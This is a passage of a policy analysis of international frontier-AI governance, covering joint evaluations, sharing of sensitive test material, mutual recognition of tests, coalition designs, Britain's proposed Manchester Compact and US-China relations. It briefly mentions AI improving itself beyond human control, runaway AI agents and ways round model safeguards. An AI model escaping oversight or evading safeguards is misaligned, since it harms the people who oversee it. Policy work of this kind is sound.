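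To compare the graders, people in each country should mark a random sample of answers without seeing the judge's marks. If the true disagreement rate is about 10%, a sample of 220 answers will usually estimate it to within 4 percentage points. The full set in the second exercise had almost 1,400 answers per language, so sampling would save a great deal of work. The teams should check a larger sample where the judge does badly, and have people mark every answer if the decision is important enough.

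Partners in a joint evaluation should publish their differences. On the reading benchmark in 2024, the three teams got scores of 73.3, 77.5 and 82.7. They published all three scores and the instructions they had given the model, instead of a 77.8 average that would have made them look united. The separate scores showed how much more the model could do when testers spent time on its instructions.

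Publication also lets others find errors, including in the reports themselves. Seah and colleagues write that Model E got worse at high temperatures and Model F didn't. The UK AI Security Institute's summary of the same exercise reports that Model F got worse and Model E didn't. The summary is probably wrong, because the full report finds the pattern in two separate analyses and suggests a cause. But the report hides the models' real names, so an outsider can't easily rerun the test to check.

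### What the guidance leaves open

The July document covers tests that a computer can mark, mostly of what a model can do. It leaves out tests of safeguards, the subject of the second exercise, and studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous, such as make a weapon. It leaves most of the problems specific to agents, the subject of the third exercise, to other publications. The members therefore have shared guidance for the easiest tests but much less for those that matter most to safety. They plan to work on agents next.

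The document recommends checking automated judges against people but sets no limit on how much they can disagree. A single limit for every test might be a mistake, because an error of 5 points hardly matters when one model scores 60% and another 90%, but is too large to tell 84% from 86%. The partners could agree on a limit for each test, based on the smallest difference in scores that would change their decision.

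The Network also calls it an open question which steps in the guidance a tester should put first if it can't afford them all, and whether a cheaper version of a test still counts as good practice. Britain can pay for both repeated runs and several human graders, but a smaller institute may have to choose between them. Its partners need to decide in advance whether to take its results seriously.

The United States influences these joint evaluations more than one would guess from the lists of participants. The document builds mainly on guidance from NIST, and NIST says that the Network's earlier list of agreed principles reflects many of CAISI's efforts. Some allies may dislike following American methods when the United States hasn't joined the recent tests. But the methods are public and anyone can check them, so relying on the United States for methods is a much milder dependence than relying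 on it for models.

### What partners can share safely

Bucknall and colleagues compared four kinds of safety work that rivals might do together. They judged it easier to write common protocols and to develop ways to verify claims, such as how much computing power a company used. They judged shared infrastructure and joint evaluations to be harder, though they didn't advise against them. Writing a protocol reveals little because it mostly involves recording what every side already knows, while an evaluation may require someone to share secrets or a way of making a model more dangerous.

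Allies have less to fear than rivals do from helping each other. Britain, for example, loses little if Japan's AI industry benefits from a joint project. But sensitive material can still leak, and a list of questions about nerve agents is just as useful to a thief whether it was copied from an ally's computer or a rival's. Allies may also push at least as hard as rivals do for standards that favour their own companies, since their partners are more likely to adopt them.

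So the ranking holds for allies, but they can safely go further down it. The three exercises don't show how far, because they relied mainly on public benchmarks and downloadable models, which any member could have obtained alone. That was a sensible way to begin, but it is weak evidence that ten governments could safely share a test for biological weapons.

The Canadian institute has argued for as much openness as possible, combined with "selective disclosure" of dangerous material, according to the UK AI Security Institute. In practice that could look like this:

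| Material | Who should get it |
|---|---|
| Protocols, settings and general test software | Everyone |
| Overall scores, with their uncertainty | Everyone |
| A newly found way round a safeguard | The developer first, then partner institutes that need it |
| Harmless test questions still in use | The institutes taking part |
| Questions about weapons, and working attack methods | Named staff at a few institutes |
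| Unreleased models | Institutes that the developer has approved |

Even harmless questions need some protection, because a developer may train its next model on them without noticing. Suppose a test has 500 questions and a model can answer 60% of them. If 100 questions leak and the model learns their answers, its score rises to 68% even though its general skill hasn't improved.

Two institutes can compare results on a dangerous subject without exchanging their questions. They first test the model on a shared set of harmless questions in the same field, such as university chemistry, and adjust their settings until the answers match. Each then runs its own secret questions and tells the other only the score and how hard the questions would be for a trained chemist. If both find a sharp rise over the previous model, that is good evidence that the new model is more capable in that subject, because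 they used different questions. If only one does, they have a reason to let a named expert from each side read the other's questions in a secure room.

This takes longer than sending a file, and secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. If the answer key contains an error, the few people allowed to see it may all miss it. An institute should therefore have at least one approved expert from another country check its secret questions before it uses them.

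## Agreeing common standards and choosing who joins

Two governments can get the same score from the same model and still respond differently. Britain might send the result to the developer, while the European Commission might demand better safeguards. To set common rules, governments have to agree on what to measure, what developers must report, whose test results count and what happens to a developer that breaks the rules. They also have to decide which countries take part, and the rival proposals differ most on this.

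### From shared tests to shared rules

Governments in a coalition first need to agree on common definitions. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. California's law on frontier models covers models trained with more than 10²⁶. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is therefore subject to the EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models but not to California's law. Governments could align these thresholds without a treaty, because the European Commission can change the EU's threshold through secondary legislation and California can amend its law.

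Allied governments would find it harder to agree on a measure of what a model can do. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed common standards that would require developers to show that their safeguards were adequate whenever a model was about to cross a set level of capability. The levels would be based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A perplexity of 8 means that the model's prediction of the next word is as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. A regulator that relied on perplexity could miss a dangerous model.

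Common standards are further along in computer security. In January 2026 the European standards body ETSI published a baseline standard for protecting AI systems from attack, with 13 principles covering a system's life from design to retirement. IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* (2026) notes that Australia already bases its legal requirements for smart devices on an earlier ETSI standard. Australia did this without a treaty, so a good technical standard can become law abroad if another government chooses to adopt it. However, the AI standard covers how to protect a model and doesn't limit what the model may do.

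The next step is common reporting. The G7 agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers in 2023, and since February 2025 the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, has run a reporting framework for it. Companies answer the same questions about how they find and manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers without verifying them. The framework makes companies easier to compare but gives them little reason to admit a failure. Shamir and Khullar (2025) complained in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* that by the G7's 2025 summit, leaders were mostly discussing growth and AI adoption.

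The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is stronger because the AI Act backs it. Companies can choose whether to sign, but those that don't must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models promise to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards, and to report serious incidents by fixed deadlines. If someone steals a model's weights, the signatory has five days to make a first report. California requires a report of such a theft only if it leads to death or injury. A shared reporting form wouldn't help much while one government counts a theft as an incident and another doesn't.

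Governments also need legal authority to pass a company's confidential report to one another. In October 2026 Britain and Canada agreed to share more information about AI security, using Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports where appropriate, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026). Officials already trust those channels, but Japan and the EU aren't in the Five Eyes.

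*Mutual recognition* goes further, because each government accepts the other's test results or certificates as if they were its own. It usually takes a treaty or trade agreement, testing bodies that both sides trust, and domestic law that lets a regulator accept a foreign certificate. Singapore and Finland have recognised each other's security labels for smart devices since 2021. This was possible because both labels draw on the same ETSI standard and testers can check a device against a fixed list of requirements, which does not yet exist for frontier models.

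Mutual recognition also depends on each government having a testing requirement that it can waive. If neither Britain nor Japan requires developers to test a model before selling it, neither gains anything by accepting the other's certificate. This is the main reason there is no mutual recognition of frontier model tests today. The closest thing is the promise by Britain and Canada to work on compatible standards "to enable recognition".

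Joint enforcement requires governments that can each act on a shared finding and that promise to act together. CoCom's members did this for exports, each applying an agreed list under its own law. Of the five governments below, only the EU and some American states can fine a developer for breaking rules written for frontier models.

| | What the law asks of frontier developers | What stands in the way of recognition |
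|---|---|---|
| United States | No federal duty to submit models for testing; California and New York have reporting laws | Federal tests are voluntary, and the results are mostly secret |
| European Union | Risk assessments, safeguards and incident reports, with fines | The AI Act provides for foreign assessors of "high-risk" products, under an agreement, but not for general-purpose models |
| Britain | No dedicated law | UK AISI gives advice and issues no certificates |
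| Japan | A 2025 law asks companies to cooperate but sets no fines | No test is compulsory |
| Canada | A proposed AI law lapsed in January 2025 | Agreement with Britain to develop standards first |

Japan may not want to go much further. After an international meeting on 9 November, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi called for closer cooperation on assessing risks but stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Mutual recognition can allow for that, because two countries can accept the same test result and draw different conclusions from it.

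### A model tested in Britain and sold in the EU and Japan

An imaginary London company has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and wants to sell it in Britain, the EU and Japan. UK AISI tests the model and privately reports several faults to the company, which fixes them.

Under today's rules, the company can then sell the model in Britain and Japan without further testing, though a cautious Japanese bank may ask for a test. In the EU, it must notify the Commission that the model is above the threshold, assess the risks and document its safeguards. If it has signed the code, it will normally need an outside evaluation too. It can offer UK AISI's findings as evidence, but the AI Office decides how much weight to give them. A recognition agreement would therefore save the company some work in the EU but almost none in Japan.

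Now suppose all three governments have made testing compulsory. A full set of tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control costs £3 million and takes 30 days. Each market also needs £500,000 of local tests, for example in its own languages. If the governments don't recognise each other's results, the company pays for three full sets and three local ones, or £10.5 million. With recognition, it pays for one full set and three local ones, or £4.5 million. Recognition also saves 60 days if the full sets would otherwise be run one after another.

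The drawback of this saving is that each extra tester might have found something the others missed. As before, suppose the model has 100 serious faults and one full set of tests finds 70 of them.

| What the governments do | Cost | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|
| Each runs the full set | £10.5 million | 3 if their errors are independent, 30 if identical |
| The EU and Japan accept the British result | £4.5 million | 30 |
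| They accept it, and each spends £1 million on different tests | £6.5 million | About 15 |

The last row assumes that each extra test finds 30% of the remaining faults. On these figures, the EU and Japan should accept the British result but use part of the saving to run tests the British didn't try. A recognition agreement that forbade further testing would save the company money but leave everyone else worse off.

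A company that can choose its tester will be tempted to choose the most lenient one. To discourage this, the three governments could plant faults in a practice model each year and give the same model to every recognised body to test. A body that found too few faults would lose recognition until it improved. Members of the International Network have some experience of comparing results in this way from their joint exercises.

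Three months after the release, Japanese testers discover that the model will help plan an attack on a water plant if the user asks in Japanese. Recognition agreements normally let a government act against a dangerous product even if it has a valid certificate, so Japan could suspend sales and tell the UK and the EU the same day. The British testers would then check whether the fault also appears in English and whether their own method missed it. Without an agreement, Japan could still report the fault, but the other governments would not have to respond.

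### Coalitions built around American technology

At Évian in June 2026, heads of AI companies urged governments to form a coalition led by the United States. American leadership has a practical advantage, since most of the AI models and chip designs are American. It would also suit the companies, which could sell to a large group of countries under rules that their own government helped write.

Dario Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes a fuller version. At home, governments would require independent tests of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They could block or withdraw a model if assessors found an unacceptable risk in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research that could speed up the other three. Abroad, a coalition of democracies would coordinate these rules, share advanced chips among trusted partners and restrict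 adversaries' access to them. Other countries might join in the longer term.

*The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026), published by the Toda Institute, a peace research body, objects that the dangers would extend beyond the coalition. A biological weapon made with a model's help would threaten people in countries that had no say in the rules. Ryan argues that a coalition can't verify what happens in countries outside it, and that it lacks legitimacy because those countries didn't help write the rules they are expected to follow. He points out that nuclear safeguards were designed for rivals as well as friends. He wants the UN General Assembly to start a process on verification, with the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks helping to set the standards.

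Ryan is right about legitimacy, and a hospital system in Kenya may well have more to lose from an AI-enabled attack than one in Boston. His argument about verification is weaker. Inspectors have to go where the most capable models are, which for now is mostly the United States, so a coalition that got inspectors into American companies would cover much of the risk even if no rival joined. Ryan also concedes that verification is hard. Negotiators spent a decade on an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention before the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

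Another difficulty for Amodei's coalition follows from his own reasoning. He wrote in September that pacing, meaning a deliberate slowdown, "will be limited by the lead that US companies have" over authoritarian rivals. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. Chinese models have consistently been months behind on test scores, but Qian thinks fear of China depends less on those scores than on loose impressions of Chinese strength. If so, the coalition might keep postponing strict standards while it waited for a bigger lead.

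How much this matters depends on the rule. A 30-day test before release doesn't stop a developer from training its next model, so the coalition would lose little of its lead. It would lose much more under a rule that delays training. On 30 November Amodei asked Congress to stop developers, for 60 to 90 days, from using their newest models to train later ones, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. If a coalition with a six-month lead lost the full 90 days on two successive models while its rivals carried on, it would lose its whole lead. The coalition could therefore adopt testing rules by itself, but it would eventually need China's agreement for long delays.

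### Rules that depend on chips or trade

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a way to encourage countries to join. Each government would regulate training at home. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would harmonise and monitor the national rules and help spread the benefits of AI. A Secure Chips Agreement would allow exports of the most advanced chips only to countries whose rules the agency had certified. Finally, the United States and its allies would train frontier models together in a public-private project with strong security.

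Chips suit this purpose better than nuclear materials in one respect. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Inspectors could start with a registry of chips and random audits. Data centres might also have to answer coded queries sent to random chips. The answers would show whether a chip was busy but not what it was working on.

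The plan relies on frontier models continuing to need enormous numbers of chips. Belfield acknowledges that it would be much less attractive if better methods reduced that need, or if developers could spread training across many small sites. He also expects the institutions to take years or decades. Governments could set up the registry much sooner, and it would help catch smugglers even if the agency were never created. The joint project is the least likely part, because American companies would have to give up their most valuable work to a body they didn't control.

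*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) also proposed certifying countries instead of companies. An international organisation would check whether each country's regulation met a common standard. Members would refuse to import products that contained AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export chips and other inputs to them. In aviation, an international body similarly audits how well each government supervises its airlines. The organisation wouldn't have to inspect every AI developer, and a small country with good regulation could qualify as easily as a large one.

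Certification would also have avoided a fault of the AI Diffusion Rule, which did not set out how Portugal could reach the top tier. But the penalty works only on a country that needs the members more than they need it. If the organisation refused to certify the United States, European hospitals and banks would have to stop using American AI products. Washington would know that few governments would accept this.

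### Smaller groups

A transatlantic working group could start smaller, with American and EU officials comparing their definitions, agreeing on one incident form and looking for tests that both would accept. The two sides have already committed to seeking an agreement on recognising each other's cybersecurity rules. The group could meet within weeks and would need no new law until it moved to mutual recognition. But it would leave out UK AISI, the strongest government tester, unless the two sides invited Britain. Either side could also refuse to continue the talks until a dispute over tariffs or ASML was settled.

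Middle powers have been the most active in signing joint statements. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which 22 leaders endorsed. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the supporters include Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore, Kenya and the European Commission, but not the United States, China, Britain or France. The leaders want mandatory tests before deployment, common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that would convene governments when AI crosses set capability levels.

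At least five of the International Network's ten members are on that list, so the group has some technical skill. It also includes the European Commission, which can fine developers. But it lacks frontier developers. The call also doesn't say which capability levels would matter or who would measure them.

France brought companies into a similar effort on 9 November. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and three others agreed to disclose known risks, prepare ways to interrupt their models and support independent assessments. Non-sensitive results would go into a public directory. The announcement gave no timetable or penalties, as Libnanews notes. That makes the agreement easy to sign, though the directory would at least let outsiders see which companies had contributed nothing.

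### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants to take this to the G20, which includes the United States, China and most other large economies. In a speech at the UN in September, Andy Burnham promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's presidency in 2027. He recalled that during the 2008 financial crisis the G20 formed small working groups to agree principles that each country then put into practice, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026). On 30 November he told MPs that he wanted leaders to sign a "Manchester Compact". The leaders are due to meet in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

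The Prime Minister's Office lists four principles:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves the public, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second should be the easiest to turn into a rule, because the EU code and US state laws already contain versions of it. The third depends on what "independent" means. In September more than 100 researchers and practitioners signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under these conditions, a developer can't own or govern its evaluator, do other significant business with it, or tie payment to its findings, and the evaluator fully controls what it publishes. Without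 them, a compact would let a developer hire a friendly consultant and call the work independent.

Nobody yet knows how to guarantee the first principle. UK AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham about this on 29 November, and the government published their letter the next day. They said that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". Signs of such self-improvement may appear only after it has begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*. The Straits Times reported that the directors also said there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them.

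Burnham turned this into a warning that the world was at a "tipping point", a firmer claim than the directors made. Enikos, a Greek site relaying Politico, cites a source who said Burnham had asked the institute to set out its strongest concerns in time for his appearance before the MPs. The letter is therefore better read as a list of what worries the institute most than as a balanced forecast. It is still the view of people who test these models before almost anyone else outside the companies.

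British officials first want agreement on technical standards, many of them already in development, which the companies could largely police themselves. UK AISI is due to publish details for discussion before the Miami summit. A formal international agreement on regulation would come later, and officials expect the United States, China or both to resist it. Andrew Strait, who led work on societal resilience at UK AISI until August, expects fully formed standards to take years to develop.

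The officials expect no separate session on technology in Miami, so they plan to raise the four principles there in private. Jonathan Black, who used to negotiate for Britain at the G20, said that officials usually meet in December or January, and again in March, to settle what a summit will try to agree. Britain therefore has about four months to turn its principles into a proposal. Burnham has said that waiting until November 2027 to act would be too late.

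His critics at home think he isn't ready. One Labour MP told Politico that Beijing and Washington had no idea what Britain wanted from the G20. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who chairs a parliamentary group on AI, said the principles, which Burnham's team had drafted over the weekend before the hearing, needed a lot of work. Britain also plans to seek an international agreement before passing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting would keep Britain from passing a law it might soon have to rewrite, but Britain would then be asking other countries to accept independent checks that it doesn't require at home. A short law on incident reports would be the kind of costly signal that makes a promise believable.

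The comparison with 2008 is encouraging in one way, because the following year the G20 set up the Financial Stability Board, which can't bind its members but has them review one another's financial rules. Peer review would suit the Compact, since a government that wouldn't accept an inspector might accept a published report by its partners. Andrew Bailey, who heads both the board and the Bank of England, called in November for more international cooperation on testing new AI models, according to Cyprus Mail. However, the finance ministers of 2008 faced an immediate crisis and already had regulators with legal powers over banks, while most G20 governments have no comparable regulators for frontier models.

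G20 agreements also need everyone's consent. If 20 members were each 95% likely to accept a text, and decided independently, the chance that all would accept it would be about 36%. Negotiators can raise that chance by weakening the text. A senior figure familiar with the British discussions described an approach almost like a "coalition of the willing", the name of the group of countries that supports Ukraine. This approach is attractive because governments that were ready could go ahead without the others. But leaving out the unwilling doesn't guarantee speed, since the Ukraine group has been working for nearly two years on security arrangements that still don't exist. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, prefers a multinational treaty (LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*), which would bind its members more firmly but probably take longest.

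### What Washington and Beijing will accept

The American government put forward its own text first. On 2 September 2026, at a meeting in North Carolina, G20 members unanimously backed the non-binding Carolina Principles, which ask governments to regulate AI sector by sector and not to create new AI regulators. Eastland reported in *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* that China and Russia agreed too. Trump will present the principles to the leaders in Miami for formal adoption, just before Burnham takes over. According to the Associated Press, Trump has also written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

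The Carolina Principles and the British plan conflict less than the two leaders do. According to MeriTalk's *G20 Members Back Light-Touch Approach to AI Regulation*, the principles support open technical standards and allow new regulation for problems that existing rules can't address. Britain could argue that a model able to improve itself is such a problem. The first stage of the British plan wouldn't need a new body, because UK AISI and CAISI already exist, but a new international regulator would directly contradict the principles.

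Washington's position may also change before November 2027. Democrats won sweeping victories in the 2026 midterm elections, and The Business Times says these and growing public concern have made a safety law more likely. Amodei has asked Congress to require risk assessments, place outside evaluators inside AI companies and let the government halt development of any model too powerful to contain easily. If Congress enacted even some of these measures, British negotiators could base the Compact on rules that American companies already had to follow.

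China presents itself as a supporter of international AI governance, and in May its vice minister of science and technology promoted that cause at a UN meeting. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) treats the campaign as a challenge to the United States. But Beijing is suspicious of American safety rules. Days before the Carolina agreement, a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television accused the United States of using safety limits to control the technology and criticised Anthropic for keeping its most powerful models from China.

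Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI when they met in Washington in late September. Their governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Before the meeting, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had urged them to find a way to define urgent safety concerns and to share AI research. Prescott (2026) wrote in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* that the summit might be remembered as a "fatal blunder" because the two sides chose ceremony over action. That may prove too harsh, since an incident channel requires little of either government and could stop one from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, though it would not prevent the incident.

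Hindustan Times' *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics* reports that Chinese experts suspect distrust between China and America runs too deep for bold new principles. They also expect that if American politicians slow their own companies down, they will try to slow Chinese ones too, by cutting off chips. Beijing may therefore see American safety laws and export controls as parts of the same policy.

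### Whether to include China

The best reason to include China is that its developers build the strongest models outside the United States and let anyone download some of them. A coalition that tested every American model could still be attacked by someone using a Chinese one. *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain* (Singer, 2026) argues that the two countries can cooperate without trust or consensus, because a dangerous model is a problem whether it comes from San Francisco or Hangzhou. Singer thinks a grand bargain is too ambitious, but warns that an agreement limited to what both sides accept today could soon be out of date.

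Allied governments have good reasons to keep China out of some of the work. Their testers share ways to get around safeguards and flaws in software that their governments use, and they couldn't safely show these to a rival's intelligence services. China would also be able to block or weaken any decision that needed unanimity. And some governments might hesitate to criticise a Chinese model if Beijing could retaliate by withholding rare earths.

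Governments could include China in the parts of the work that reveal little and benefit everyone, and keep the rest among allies.

| Work | With China? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of serious incidents and levels of capability | Yes | Reveals little, and makes Chinese and American claims comparable |
| Urgent warnings about an AI agent out of control | Yes | Both sides gain if the other stops it |
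| General methods for testing | Yes | The Network already publishes them |
| Mutual recognition of results | Not yet | Each side would have to trust the other's testers |
| Unreleased models, attack methods and unfixed flaws | No | A rival could use them |

The G20 suits the first three rows because China is already a member, while a smaller group of allies suits the last two. If the British tried to cover everything in one agreement, the result would probably be too weak for the allies or too intrusive for China.

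### Comparing the designs, with and without the United States

| Design | Members | How far it goes | Likely speed | Enforcement | If the United States stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition of democracies led by the US | Trusted partners | Coordinated rules, shared chips | A year or more | National law, denial of chips | It can't work as designed |
| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | Countries with certified rules | Monitoring and audits | Years or decades | Denial of chips | Other chip suppliers would have to act without it |
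| Certification of countries | Any country that meets the standard | National regulation | Years | Trade restrictions | Members would have to refuse American AI |
| Transatlantic working group | US and EU | Matching definitions and forms | Months | None | It ends |
| Middle-power group | Open to any government | Tests and incident reports | Months to begin | Members' own laws | It continues, with less access to models |
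| Manchester Compact | G20, or those willing | Principles, then standards | November 2027 | None so far | It shrinks to a coalition of the willing |

The most ambitious coalition designs depend most on the US government. The groups that could operate without it have so far promised the least, because they have few frontier models to regulate.

Allied governments still have leverage through their markets. If a developer earns $12 billion a year in the EU, Britain, Japan and Canada, it won't give that up to avoid $100 million of tests. These governments could therefore agree on one test and one incident report form, and require both from anyone who sells a frontier model to their citizens. Many developers would probably send the same reports to Washington, because writing a second version costs more. Four conflicting sets of rules would give a developer more reason to skip the smaller markets.

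But a law on sales can't stop a developer from training a dangerous model in Texas or releasing it there first. The American government could also tell the developer not to give the model to foreign testers, as it reportedly asked two companies to do in September. The coalition would then have to drop its rule or keep the model from its own citizens. This risk is greatest for restricted models, where early access matters most and the American government already helps decide who gets it.

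The allies could reduce that risk by making their rules easy for the United States to join. They could use NIST's testing methods, which the Network's guidance already draws on, and accept CAISI's results from the start if CAISI showed them its methods and findings. An American administration that disliked international regulators could then join by exchanging test results, without accepting a new body or changing federal law. American companies would benefit immediately, because a model that CAISI had tested wouldn't need the same tests again in London, Brussels or Tokyo.
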